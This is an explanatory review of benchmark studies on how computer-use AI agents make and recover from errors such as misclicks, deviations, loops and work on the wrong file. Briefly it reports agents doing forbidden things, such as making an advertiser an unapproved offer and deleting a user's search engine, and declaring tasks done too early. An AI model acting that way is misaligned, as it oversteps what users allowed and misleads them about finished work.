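Repeated successes also don't show that an agent recovers from its errors, because an agent that never errs on an easy task gets the same score as one that errs and repairs the damage every time. RoTS-32B, which Bu and colleagues trained partly on examples of recovery, had a rate of success on all four runs that was 71% of its single-run rate. The figure was 45% for OpenCUA-32B and 70% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, which did not have that training. The training therefore may not explain RoTS-32B's advantage over OpenCUA-32B.

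*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* turns an agent's earlier runs into a program that carries out the task. On OSWorld 2.0, these programs were more consistent than the base agent but succeeded less often. Their success rate in all three runs was 96% of their single-run rate, compared with 80% for the agent, but it was only 16.8%, compared with the agent's 22.4%. A program that does nearly the same thing each time will pass or fail the same tasks each time, whether or not it can repair an error.

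The strongest recent models are still inconsistent on some kinds of work. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests office work alongside coworkers rather than clicking specifically, reports that Astra 6.2 at its highest setting succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded every time on 50.0%, compared with the roughly 32% expected if all tasks were equally hard. On another 32 tasks, it passed some runs and failed others. In half of those 32, the agent did something forbidden in a failing run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer, an error that more accurate clicking would not prevent.

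### Success by episode length

The most obvious way to test the model on clicks would be to plot success rates on computer-use tasks against task length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that completion falls toward zero on the longest workflows, while partial scores stay high. The independent-error model predicts that completion will fall with length, but so does almost any other explanation of why long tasks are difficult.

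If Claude Opus 4.8 passed each of a task's 27 or so checkpoints independently and with the same probability, it would need a 94% chance at each checkpoint to complete 20.6% of the tasks, as it did. Its partial score would then be about 94%, but it was actually 54.8%. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists later results for Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.3% of the tasks. The same calculation gives a partial score of about 97%, but its actual partial score was 77.7%.

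Runs that fail therefore tend to miss many checkpoints. An early error may have spoiled everything that depended on it, or the agent may have stopped partway through. Some tasks may also have been too hard for it throughout. The scores fit all of these explanations, but they rule out the possibility that most failed runs were nearly perfect except for one slip.

Another problem with plotting success against length is that long tasks differ from short ones in more than the number of clicks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents mostly handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. A longer workflow has more constraints to remember and more messages to miss, so success could fall with length even if the agents never misclicked.

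If researchers measure length by the steps an agent took, failure can also cause length. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its agent averaged 218.9 steps across all runs on OSWorld 2.0 but 186.3 in the runs that scored above zero, so the runs that scored zero must have averaged more than 218.9. The difference is smaller for the larger Qwen-CUA-Max, which averaged 207.0 steps across all runs and 195.0 in those that scored above zero. A lost agent often keeps trying until it reaches the step limit, so its run counts as long because it failed.

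Counting the fewest steps a task needs avoids that problem, but the count may not match how the agent works. Spreadsheet tasks are among the longer ones in the original OSWorld, according to Epoch AI, and they are also the ones where a script most easily replaces clicks. One task, marking multiple-choice exams and recording the scores, needs 104 steps by hand. An agent that writes a short program could do much of it with very few clicks, and a plot based on the count would wrongly treat its success as 104 accurate steps.

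The original OSWorld also has too few long tasks to show much about them. Only 5% of its tasks, about 18, need more than 50 steps, so a few faulty or scriptable ones could change the curve considerably.

Repetitive tasks like those in *OS-Marathon* would allow a better comparison, because researchers can lengthen an expense report by adding receipts without making any single receipt harder to enter. They could measure how often the agent enters one receipt correctly, raise that rate to the power of 5, 10 or 20, and compare the result with the agent's success rate on reports with that many receipts. To find out whether any shortfall came from earlier mistakes, they could correct the form after each receipt in half of the runs and leave errors in place in the other half.

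## How often do agents get back on course in ordinary runs?

To measure how often agents correct their own errors, researchers have to review ordinary runs step by step, without planting errors or fixing any. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How GUI Agents Fail*, using the GraceBench benchmark on real Android phones. Eleven models attempted 169 tasks in ten apps, including TikTok and the map app Amap. Each model tried every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with detailed directions, for a total of 3,718 runs.

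In GraceBench, "recovery" means returning to a valid path. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Lost in Recovery*. They push an agent off course, and it must then restore an earlier state to count as recovered. An agent can meet either standard and still not finish the task.

### How GraceBench labels a step

For each app, an AI agent explored the screens and built a graph, which Zhang and colleagues reviewed by hand. Each node is a screen, and each edge is an action that leads from one screen to another. The ten graphs contain 2,909 nodes and 3,116 edges. For each task, the researchers picked out the part of the graph that leads toward the goal, including alternative routes. The reference routes average about seven steps, counting the one that opens the app.

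AI evaluators then compared video of each step with the graph and gave the step one of four labels. If the task is to read the comments on a song, tapping the song is "on path", because it follows a valid transition. Tapping beside it, which changes nothing, is "stagnation". Opening the user's profile instead is a "deviation", because it leaves the task's part of the graph. Pressing Back to return to the song list is a "recovery".

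The return rate is the share of deviations that end in a return, counting consecutive off-path steps as one deviation. The return delay is the average number of steps from the first off-path step to the return, excluding deviations that never end in one. If the agent undoes a wrong tap with its next action, the delay is 1.

The return rate leaves out the mildest misclicks, taps that do nothing, because they count as stagnation. It could also miss a tap on the wrong item, which might be labelled as on path if the next screen looks right. The rate therefore mostly describes what happens after a visibly wrong screen appears, and it covers planning errors as well as misclicks. Human experts checked 3,487 of the labelled steps. Their agreement with the AI labels was 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

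### Most deviations end quickly

Depending on the model and the instructions, agents got back on course after 56% to 86% of their deviations, taking an average of 1.4 to 2.3 steps to do so. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% still contained a deviation or a loop of repeated, useless actions.

The table gives results for six of the models with the short instructions.

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that were deviations | Return rate | Average return delay |
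|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 1.8 steps |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% | 1.7 steps |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 85.8% | 1.5 steps |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 24.6% | 80.4% | 1.6 steps |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% | 2.0 steps |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 46.5% | 61.5% | 2.3 steps |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for graphical interfaces, shows that an agent can have a high return rate and still fail often. If a run that ends off course counts as lost, the model's figures correspond to per-step chances of about 0.4 for returning and 0.1 for becoming lost in the three-state chain described earlier. These nearly match the values for the "quick agent" that completed 59% of 50-step tasks. But that agent misclicked on only 5% of its steps, while about half of UI-TARS's steps were deviations.

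With a delay of two steps, this suggests a rough cycle of two steps off course, one step back and one step of progress before the next deviation. At that pace, GraceBench's limit of 15 actions per run would allow about four steps of progress, well short of the average route. UI-TARS completed only 30% to 36% of the required transitions.

The 15-action limit may also have lowered the return rate, since an agent that went wrong on its thirteenth action had at most two actions left to get back on course. But Zhang and colleagues kept the agents away from payments, orders and account changes, which ruled out many errors that an agent could not have undone. The return rate may therefore be lower in unrestricted use.

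### Why did the most successful agent recover least?

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks and had the lowest recovery score with both sets of instructions. The score gives full credit for getting back on course after one step, half credit after two, and none if the agent never does. Sol's delays were about average, so its low score came mostly from the times it never got back on course.

One hypothesis is that strong agents make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to fix. If Sol avoids the slips that a weaker model makes and then fixes, most of its remaining errors will be hard to fix, and its return rate will fall even if it is better at fixing any given error. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score depends on which errors each agent happens to make.

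Results from the other models give this idea limited support. With detailed instructions, models that completed more tasks tended to have lower return rates (a rank correlation of −0.63). With short instructions, the correlation was only −0.17, partly because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did badly on both measures.

Sol may also have taken routes that work but are missing from the graph. It completed 63.9% of tasks under either set of instructions, but it made 73.9% of the required transitions with detailed directions and 62.6% without them. It apparently reached the same number of goals by less standard routes, and the evaluators may have labelled some of those as deviations without a return. Across all models, about 537 successful runs contained a deviation, but only 408 successful runs are recorded as returning from every one. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but some agents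 seem to have reached the goal without ever returning to the mapped path.

A fairer comparison would give different agents the same error. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AndroidFlux*, using another set of phone tasks. They replayed a recorded run up to its first error, then let a different agent continue, with nothing in the history to show that anything was wrong. These are not ordinary runs, and "recovery" here means finishing the task.

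In 312 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 62.2% of tasks when it took over one step before an error and 58.3% when it took over just after. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 36.9% to 29.5%, and GUI-Owl-7B from 40.4% to 27.2%. The average drop across 18 agents was modest, at about seven percentage points, but Lim and colleagues included only errors that they judged recoverable.

Capable general models therefore handled these errors no worse than weak ones did, which suggests that Sol's low score reflects the errors it made and how GraceBench labelled them. However, Lim and colleagues tested two other GPT-5.6 models but not Sol.

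Their results are less clear on whether stronger agents make errors that are harder to recover from. People checked a smaller set of errors made by six models. General-purpose models recovered from 24% and 29% of the errors made by the two strongest of the six, compared with 61% of those made by the mid-ranking Gemini Flash 3.0. But they recovered from just 10% of the errors made by the weakest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, the lowest rate of all. Each of the six models contributed only 9 to 17 errors, and every error came from a different task, so some models' errors may look harder because the tasks were harder.

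The kind of error seemed to matter more. Lim and colleagues call it an "execution error" when the agent aims at the right control but gets the wrong result, for instance because the tap lands on a neighbouring control. A "direction error" is a successful action that leads away from the goal. The three models whose errors were easiest to repair also had the largest share of execution errors. Lim and colleagues suggest that the plan is still sound after an execution error, so the agent can often repeat the step.

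That is encouraging for misclicks caused by poor aim. The cases even leave out some of the misclicks that are easiest to correct, because under the labelling rules a first missed tap doesn't count as an error if it does no harm and the agent can retry.

### Does returning help the agent finish?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agent in each run got back on course within three decisions of its first deviation. They compared runs with the same task and instructions, where the agent had gone off course at a similar point after similar progress. Agents that returned within three decisions completed 25.9% of the tasks, while those that did not completed 12.8%. The comparison included 1,035 runs, and the 95% interval for the difference is 8 to 18 percentage points.

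This doesn't prove that returning doubles the chance of success. An agent may return quickly because its error was minor, and a minor error also leaves the rest of the task easier. The matching accounts for the error's timing but not for its difficulty or which model made it. A separate analysis that adjusts for the model still finds a difference of about 10 points.

The agent returned from every deviation in 1,301 runs, but it completed the task in only 408 of them (31%). An agent that closes the wrong page and goes back to the search results still has to choose the right result, and it may have used too many of its 15 actions to finish.

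In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between resuming correct work and finishing in longer runs that involved no clicking. They analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 text-terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and put the agent on a path that could no longer solve the task, so briefly opening the wrong menu would not count.

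Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained such a mistake. The rate was 72% for software repair and 19% for terminal work, which the study calls "computer use". Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software tests show agents when they have made an error and when they have fixed it.

Mistakes in the terminal runs also came in clusters. The next step was wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step, but 5.3% after a correct one. Difficult tasks could produce some of this clustering even if no mistake caused another. At the 58.1% rate, a streak of wrong steps lasts about 2.4 steps on average, only slightly longer than the delays in GraceBench. So these agents also returned to reasonable steps fairly soon, but they seldom solved the task.

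### Loops of useless clicks

When an agent doesn't recover, it often repeats itself. In GraceBench, 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful runs under detailed instructions and 27% under short ones. In failed runs with a loop, looping took up more than 60% of the steps. An agent can also loop without leaving the path, for example by repeatedly tapping an unresponsive button. Such loops occurred in 126 successful runs that had no deviation.

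A missed click can start a loop of repeated actions. *BrowserForge* (2026), a study of agents on websites, found that in 29% of runs the agent clicked the same coordinates at least four times while the page stayed the same. It had missed its target and failed to detect the miss from the unchanged page. In another 22% of runs the agent kept returning to earlier pages, and a further 20% ended in repeated scrolling.

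Loops can also occur when the screen does change. Bu and colleagues describe an agent that kept clicking buttons next to the right one while trying to set double line spacing. If the model misjudges a button's position in the same way each time, retrying will not help. The formula for effective per-step reliability assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, so it overestimates reliability in such cases. Running the models at temperature 0 may have contributed to the loops in GraceBench, because a model then always chooses its most likely output, and a nearly identical screen will often lead to the same action.

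A separate program can detect when an agent is stuck in a loop. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), if an action repeatedly produces no visible change, the program makes the agent switch methods, for example from clicking a menu to using a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the program makes the agent change its overall strategy. The program also bars the repeated action.

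Blocking the repeated action may be necessary, because a warning often doesn't stop the agent. *CANDID* (2026) tested locally run agents on OSWorld and found that they repeated the exact same action 61.5% of the time after a loop breaker intervened. By then they already had evidence of the problem, so better error detection alone would not have stopped the repetition.

### Misclicks on their own

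None of these studies reports how often agents recover from misclicks alone. The closest figure comes from *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of specialist materials-science programs. They read runs by one model, Doubao-seed-1-8, and found at least one grounding error in about 30% of those that used a graphical interface. The agent corrected itself in half of the runs with errors and never got back on course in the rest. They don't say how many runs they inspected, so the numbers are rough.

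The 50% is also a rate per run, and the rate per misclick could be higher. For example, if each affected run had contained three misclicks and the agent had to repair all three to stay on course, a 79% chance of repairing each one would produce the same 50%. Some of the runs did contain several misclicks. In one, the agent was trying to arrange two spectra side by side but kept clicking similar-looking toolbar icons. Each wrong click opened another data window, and by step 40 there were 19. The agent ran out of steps without finding the right icon.

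*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) measures the share of clicks that move the task forward in ordinary desktop runs, which was 86.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.5% for its successor. The successor's other clicks include accurate ones that followed a bad plan, so its misclick rate was probably below 7.5%. These figures don't show how often agents correct their misclicks.

Misclicks also seem to explain only a minority of the failures in *MatToolBench*. About 15% of the inspected runs never got back on course after a grounding error, and Doubao failed 76% of the graphical tasks. If the inspected runs were typical, uncorrected misclicks account for about a fifth of Doubao's failures. In other runs, the agent declared the task finished too early or did not know how the software worked.

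## Which errors do agents recover from once they have been made?

*AndroidFlux* gave different agents the same errors on phones. Bu and colleagues did the same on desktop computers with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It covers 11 kinds of error and varies how long each has gone uncorrected. "Recovery" here means finishing the task.

### How the test works

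Bu and colleagues started from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents, including OpenAI's o3, UI-TARS and three versions of OpenCUA. Experts marked each run's root-cause step, the earliest uncorrected action that made the run fail, and gave the error one or more labels. They also corrected unrelated mistakes before that step, so each test case contains one known error. This produced 1,216 test cases at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5.

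In each case, software replays the recorded actions on a working desktop up to the chosen depth. The tested agent then takes control, with the replayed actions in its history as if it had taken them itself. It must finish the original task within 50 steps, including the replayed ones. The results are averages over three runs.

In one case, a user wanted Chrome to stop opening funbrain.com whenever it started. The recorded agent chose the right setting, but then clicked a different startup option, opened the Appearance page, went to the search-engine settings and opened the menu beside one of the search engines. OpenCUA then took over, opened the menu beside Bing and clicked "Delete". These clicks seem to have landed where the agents aimed them, but the user lost a search engine and still had the wrong startup setting.

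### Does depth 0 include the error?

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways. In their account of the experiments, it is a stretch of the run that they verified as correct, so the tested agent takes over before any error. But their conference slides define depth as the number of steps after the root cause, which would make depth 0 the state just after the error. Hu and colleagues, who later extended the method to depths of up to 25 steps, use the second definition. The benchmark's code would show which definition the experiments used, but in May 2026 Bu and colleagues listed the code as still in preparation.

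The Chrome case supports the first reading. Its depth is 5, and the replay shows five actions after the agent chose the right setting. If the first of those actions is the root-cause step, then depth 1 is the state just after the error and depth 0 is the state before it.

The scores also fit this reading. The four tested agents that have results on the full OSWorld tasks all scored higher at depth 0 than on those tasks, by 11 to 20 percentage points. One would expect this if depth 0 gives an agent a head start with no error in it, although the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

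The table shows how often six agents finished the task. The sixth column is the result at depth 1 divided by the result at depth 0. The last column gives the share of cases in which the agent's reasoning recognised an earlier error.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Success kept after one error | Error awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 84% | 65.4% |
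| GPT 5.1 with Jedi | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 79% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 82% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 86% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 74% | 46.3% |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 71% | 33.9% |

Comparisons between agents (down a column) are less reliable than comparisons of one agent across depths (along a row). Most of the recorded runs came from a different agent, so Bu and colleagues had to convert each history into the tested agent's format, and some agents may handle converted histories better than others. The conversion is the same at every depth, so it should distort an agent's decline less.

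Bu and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-VL-Plus, the agent that did best at every depth after the error. All these models were released in 2025 or earlier, so their absolute success rates are out of date.

### How much success survives one error?

If depth 0 is error-free, the sixth column estimates R, the probability that an agent repairs one of these errors. After a repair, the agent faces the same step as at depth 0 and has the same chance of finishing the task. Its success rate at depth 1 should therefore be R times its success rate at depth 0, which gives an R of about 0.84 for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

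At a 5% misclick rate, an R of 0.84 raises success on 50-step tasks from 8% to about 65%. The lowest R in the table, 0.71 for GPT 5.1, gives a success rate of 46%, and the highest, 0.86 for UI-TARS, gives 70%. With only about 300 cases at each depth, chance could shift each ratio by several points, so the order of the agents means little.

R could be higher for errors in general, because every case comes from a failed run whose root cause is an error the original agent never corrected. A missed click that the agent noticed and corrected could not become a test case. But these ratios may also overstate how well agents recover from their own errors. Qwen3-VL-Plus and GPT 5.1 supplied none of the failed runs, so they faced only other models' errors. An agent that has misread an icon may misread it again when it checks its work, while a different agent might read it correctly.

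The phone results from *AndroidFlux* allow the same calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its success rate when it took over just after an error instead of just before it, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 80%, and GUI-Owl-7B kept 67%. These figures are probably somewhat high because the test left out unrecoverable errors. Still, the two studies roughly agree, and both give far higher values than the 18.74% recovery rate that *ReflectPO* reported for a small text-only agent.

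If the slides are right that depth 0 already includes the error, none of these values of R for the desktop agents is valid. The benchmark would have no error-free starting point, and the ratio would measure only the harm from one more step on the wrong path.

### The cost of carrying on

The success rate keeps falling as the recorded agent goes further off course. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 46.1% of tasks at depth 1 and 33.5% at depth 5, a relative drop of about 8% per extra step. The other five agents had relative drops of between 9% and 11% per step.

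These losses give a rough estimate of how quickly a repairable error becomes permanent. In the three-state chain, an agent that fails to return on a given step has a probability b/(1 − r) of becoming lost on that step. The earlier example used r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, which gives about 7%, slightly below the measured losses. But the loss may not all come from damage to the computer. A deeper case also puts more wrong steps into the agent's history, and these may lead it to continue with a bad plan, as OpenCUA may have done when it deleted Bing.

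The decline slows with depth. Qwen3-VL-Plus lost about 11% of its success per step between depths 1 and 3, but only about 5% per step between depths 3 and 5. The other agents show the same pattern to varying degrees. The decline may slow because some errors ruin the task within a step or two, leaving mostly errors that the agent can repair just as well later.

### Near misses, wrong buttons and wrong objects

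Bu and colleagues also report success by error type, averaged over the four depths. Each count is the number of source runs with that label.

| Error | Source runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text typed | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong interface element, such as a button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action without effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Click or drag that missed | 105 | 35.2% |
| Necessary step skipped | 67 | 28.6% |
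| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge about the program | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Task misunderstood | 23 | 16.7% |
| Work on the wrong file, cell range, column or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

A misclick can fall into several of these rows. In the invoice example, clicking below the paperclip is a miss, and if nothing happens, it is also an action without effect. Clicking the insert-picture icon is a wrong interface element error, and choosing invoice 2014 is a wrong file error. The wrong file is by far the worst of these errors to inherit, even though the agent may have clicked exactly where it intended.

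Clicking the wrong button usually makes the program do something the agent did not expect, such as opening the image gallery. But when the agent works on the wrong object, the program responds as expected. If the agent makes column C bold instead of column D, the next screenshot shows a bold column, and saving the file works as planned. To find the error, the agent would have to compare the column with the instruction again, which it has already done wrong once.

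The repair also takes more steps. In an example from Bu and colleagues, an agent enters an age formula in a spreadsheet in cell C2 instead of D2. It has to undo the entry, move one cell to the right and enter the formula again. If it had copied the formula down the column before noticing, it would also have to remove the copies. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely restore an earlier state unless someone tells them to.

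A near miss more often leaves the plan and the data intact, and Hu and colleagues point out that execution errors show up in the next screenshot. Typing errors are similar, and they have the highest success rate in the table. One agent typed "5.5" into a colour setting without clearing the old value, so the field read "55155.9". The agent could see that this was wrong, and it selected the text and replaced it.

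The other low-scoring errors tend not to trigger an error message, because the action is valid even though it is wrong for the task. In one case, an agent had to export a slide as an image called res.png but clicked "Save" in the export window before typing that name, so the program would have saved the image under a different one. In another, an agent had to save a report to the desktop but gave the terminal only a file name, so the report went into the user's home folder.

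### When a near miss does more harm

A success rate of 35.2% is still low for clicks that were only slightly off. One reason is that a missed click can hit something else. In one case, an agent had to install an extension in a code editor from a file. It didn't realise it had already opened the Extensions view, so it tried to click the Extensions icon again, missed, and opened the File menu. This did no damage to the computer, and the agent could have closed the menu and carried on. Instead, it treated the menu as part of the task and searched it for an "Install from VSIX" command that was not there. It then gave up its original plan and opened the extension file as an ordinary document.

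Another reason is that an agent may keep missing, like the one that repeatedly clicked beside the control for double line spacing. It had already selected the right paragraphs, so clicking a neighbouring formatting button would have changed them. The misses may therefore have left new errors for the next agent to undo.

Bu and colleagues label this case as a wrong interface element, although the description fits a missed click just as well. A screenshot can't always show whether the agent aimed at the wrong button or aimed at the right one and missed. The eight-point gap between these two categories may therefore be weak evidence of which is easier to repair. It could also be due to chance, since the figures come from 105 and 64 source runs. The gap between either category and the 12.7% for wrong objects is too large to dismiss in the same way.

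The labels also overlap. If Bu and colleagues used every source run at all four depths, the table's 518 labels cover 304 runs, or about 1.7 labels per run. For example, a drag that stopped one row short could be labeled both a miss and work on the wrong cell range.

### Hard errors or hard tasks?

The figures by error type don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the error itself. Agents might work on the wrong cell range mainly in complicated spreadsheets, where they would often fail anyway. Separating the error's effect from the task's difficulty would require each category's success rate at depth 0, but Bu and colleagues give only the average over all depths.

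The six agents in the first table finished an average of 43% of tasks at depth 0. Suppose agents would also finish 43% of the wrong-object tasks from an error-free start, and that each depth has the same number of cases. Success at depths 1, 3 and 5 would then have to average only about 3% to give the 12.7% average over all four depths, so agents would almost never finish a task after one of these errors.

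If success on these tasks instead fell with depth in the same proportion as it does overall, agents would finish only about 17% of them even without the error, and working on the wrong object would be no harder to repair than other mistakes. The true answer is probably between these two cases, since there is good reason to expect such errors to be harder to see and undo. The 12.7% figure does not directly measure how often agents repair them.

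The same arithmetic suggests that the tasks differ in difficulty. If agents finished 43% of the wrong-button tasks from an error-free start, an overall average of 43.1% would mean that clicking the wrong button did not reduce their chance of finishing. More likely, these errors happened on easier tasks and did reduce that chance somewhat.

A tested agent may also repeat the original misunderstanding, because it reads the same instruction that may have led the first agent to the wrong slide. This would lower success for misunderstood tasks and wrong objects, but not for missed clicks. The difference remained after training on recovery. Bu and colleagues' RoTS-32B, which had this training, completed 52.3% of the cases with a wrong interface element and 20.9% of those with a wrong object.

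### Noticing an error and finishing the task

Bu and colleagues measured awareness separately from recovery by having a judge model read the agent's first piece of reasoning after it took over. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, was also one of the tested agents, but its verdicts matched human annotators' at least 96% of the time for each of the three agents checked.

Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised an error in 65.4% of cases but finished only 39% of tasks on average at depths 1 to 5. OpenCUA-7B recognised an error in 46.3% of cases and finished 24% of tasks. The agents must have failed some of these tasks after noticing that something was wrong.

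The clearest contrast is between GPT 5.1 alone and GPT 5.1 paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding. In the pair, GPT 5.1 decides what to click and describes it, and Jedi finds it on the screen. Awareness was almost the same, at 33.9% for GPT 5.1 alone and 34.6% for the pair. But at depth 1 the pair finished 44.2% of tasks, compared with 16.5% for GPT 5.1 alone.

Bu and colleagues conclude that, with the same awareness, an agent repairs errors more effectively when it has a separate grounding model. That is probably true, but the advantage is not specific to repairs. GPT 5.1 with the grounding model finished 2.4 times as many tasks as GPT 5.1 alone at depth 0, which seems to contain no error, and 2.7 times as many at depth 1. Most of the difference therefore existed before there was anything to repair, probably because GPT 5.1 clicks inaccurately on its own. An agent needs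 accurate clicks to undo a mistake, just as it does for the rest of the task.

Bu and colleagues describe awareness as a prerequisite for recovery, but the results don't show that an agent has to state that something went wrong in order to recover. UI-TARS recognised an error in 38.0% of cases, far less often than Qwen3-VL-Plus, yet the two kept a similar share of their success after one error. The pair with Jedi finished more tasks at depth 1 than its awareness rate would allow if it could recover only from errors it had mentioned. This comparison is rough because the awareness rate is an average, and the rate at depth 1 may be higher.

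Agents can recover without being counted as aware of the error in two ways. Some noticed the error a step or two later, which the judge missed because it saw only the first piece of reasoning. Also, some errors can be fixed without being diagnosed: if a click had no effect, the agent can see that the button is still there and click it, without ever mentioning that an earlier click failed.

Detailed advice helped only a little. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 42.9% of the tasks on its own, averaged over all depths. In a separate experiment, it finished 46.1% with advice from a second model, Qwen3-Max, which studied earlier attempts, tried to identify the step that had gone wrong and suggested a fix. Qwen3-Max recognised the error in only 67.1% of cases, so some of its advice was probably wrong, and better advice might have helped more.

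## Why do some errors go unnoticed?

Bu and colleagues followed errors for at most five steps, so the screenshot of the wrong action was still in the agent's memory when it took over. On a long task, an agent may work for another 50 steps before an error shows, and by then the screenshot of the error may no longer be in memory. Hu and colleagues tested agents under these conditions with the benchmark OS-RecoveryEval.

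### A test with longer delays

Hu and colleagues used the 184 tasks of MyPCBench, which simulates one person's computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a calendar and a professional network. Six agents attempted every task three times. When an agent failed a task all three times, Hu and colleagues kept the run with the highest partial score. This gave them 619 failed runs, which averaged about 60 steps.

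Graduate students then marked each run's root-cause step and corrected any unrelated slips before it. Software replayed the run to a depth of 0 (just after the error), 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past the root-cause step and returned control to the agent that made the error. Hu and colleagues left out a depth if the run had already ended or the original agent had already recognised its error. That left 2,250 takeover states, from 619 at depth 0 to 180 at depth 25.

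Each agent was tested in each of its states with three different prompts. The first contained only an instruction to continue the task. The second included a notice that an error in an earlier step had made the task fail. The third also specified the step, the application and the type of error. "Recovery" here means finishing the task with every item on the scoring list satisfied. The agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots.

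### How many failures begin with a misclick?

In 6.0% of the failed runs, the root cause was that the agent aimed at the right target but missed. In another 7.3%, it was that the agent chose the wrong interface element. Together, these misclicks caused about 13% of the failures. Typing errors and wrong parameters bring the total for execution errors to the 19.1% given earlier.

The true share of misclicks may be higher, because some wrong clicks are counted in other categories. For example, EvoCUA-32B had to find the wage on the user's most recent tax return. It saw the filings for 2024 and 2023 and opened the one for 2023. Hu and colleagues call this a planning error, but it closely resembles clicking invoice 2014 instead of 2041. Their perception category also includes "ineffective actions" (12.6% of failures), some of which may be clicks that hit nothing.

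Other studies that give each failure a single cause find similar shares. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* attributes 9 of 122 genuine failures (7%) to wrong coordinates or controls. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute 25 of 204 OSWorld failures (12%) to grounding and interaction, a category that includes faulty drags and text entry, and 110 to reasoning and control.

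The share is much larger if a failure can have several labels. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found missed targets in 27.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld and 70% of its failures on WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small click targets. But a missed click in a failed run may not have caused the failure.

### Do agents fix visible slips at once?

At depth 0 and without a hint, the agents recovered in 48 of the 619 cases. They recovered from 33 of the 118 execution errors (28%) but only 15 of the 501 other errors (3%).

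The stronger agents, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, did better. Together they made at most 37 execution errors and must have recovered from at least 17 of them (46% or more), because the other three agents recovered in only 16 cases of any kind. By the same arithmetic, the stronger agents recovered from at most 15% of their other errors.

The agents recovered from 33 execution errors in each of three conditions: without a hint, when they knew that an error existed, and when they knew where it was. Hu and colleagues explain that a misclick or typing error is immediately visible on the screen, so agents either fix it right away or fail regardless of hints.

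This explanation is plausible, but a lack of ability could produce the same result. At least 81 of the 118 execution errors came from the three weaker agents, which complete only 5% to 18% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start. One of these agents might correct the misclick after a hint but fail the rest of the task, and the count would not change because it includes only finished tasks.

The original runs also show that agents can overlook execution errors for a long time. Execution errors produced an average of about 3.5 takeover states each, compared with 3.7 for other errors. If the agents had recognised their execution errors much sooner, there would have been far fewer states at the greater depths.

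An agent can also miss clearly visible signs of an error. The largest category of failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 36 of the 122, is agents repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

### Errors that leave a plausible screen

Most root causes in OS-RecoveryEval were perception mistakes, planning mistakes, stopping too early, or running out of steps. Such errors rarely trigger a warning. Across all failed runs, a median of 17 steps passed before the error surfaced, and 60% of errors surfaced only at the final step.

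Without a hint, the agents showed error awareness in only 20% to 38% of their takeover states, even though the judge model counted a remark made at any point after the takeover. Bu and colleagues counted only the first piece of reasoning. In the runs from depth 0 where an agent noticed the error, it took an average of 9 to 42 steps to do so, depending on the agent.

The agents with higher success rates were only somewhat more aware of their errors. GPT 5.5 completes 85.0% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start and has an awareness rate of 37.7%, while OpenCUA-72B completes 5.1% and has an awareness rate of 20.2%. This comparison probably understates GPT 5.5's ability to notice errors, because its cases come only from the 27 tasks that it failed three times, while OpenCUA-72B's come from 166 tasks, many of which were presumably easier.

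The screen can also look correct when something else on the computer has changed, such as a configuration file. So when Bang and colleagues test whether an agent has restored an earlier state, they also replay the remaining actions of a successful run and check that the task still succeeds.

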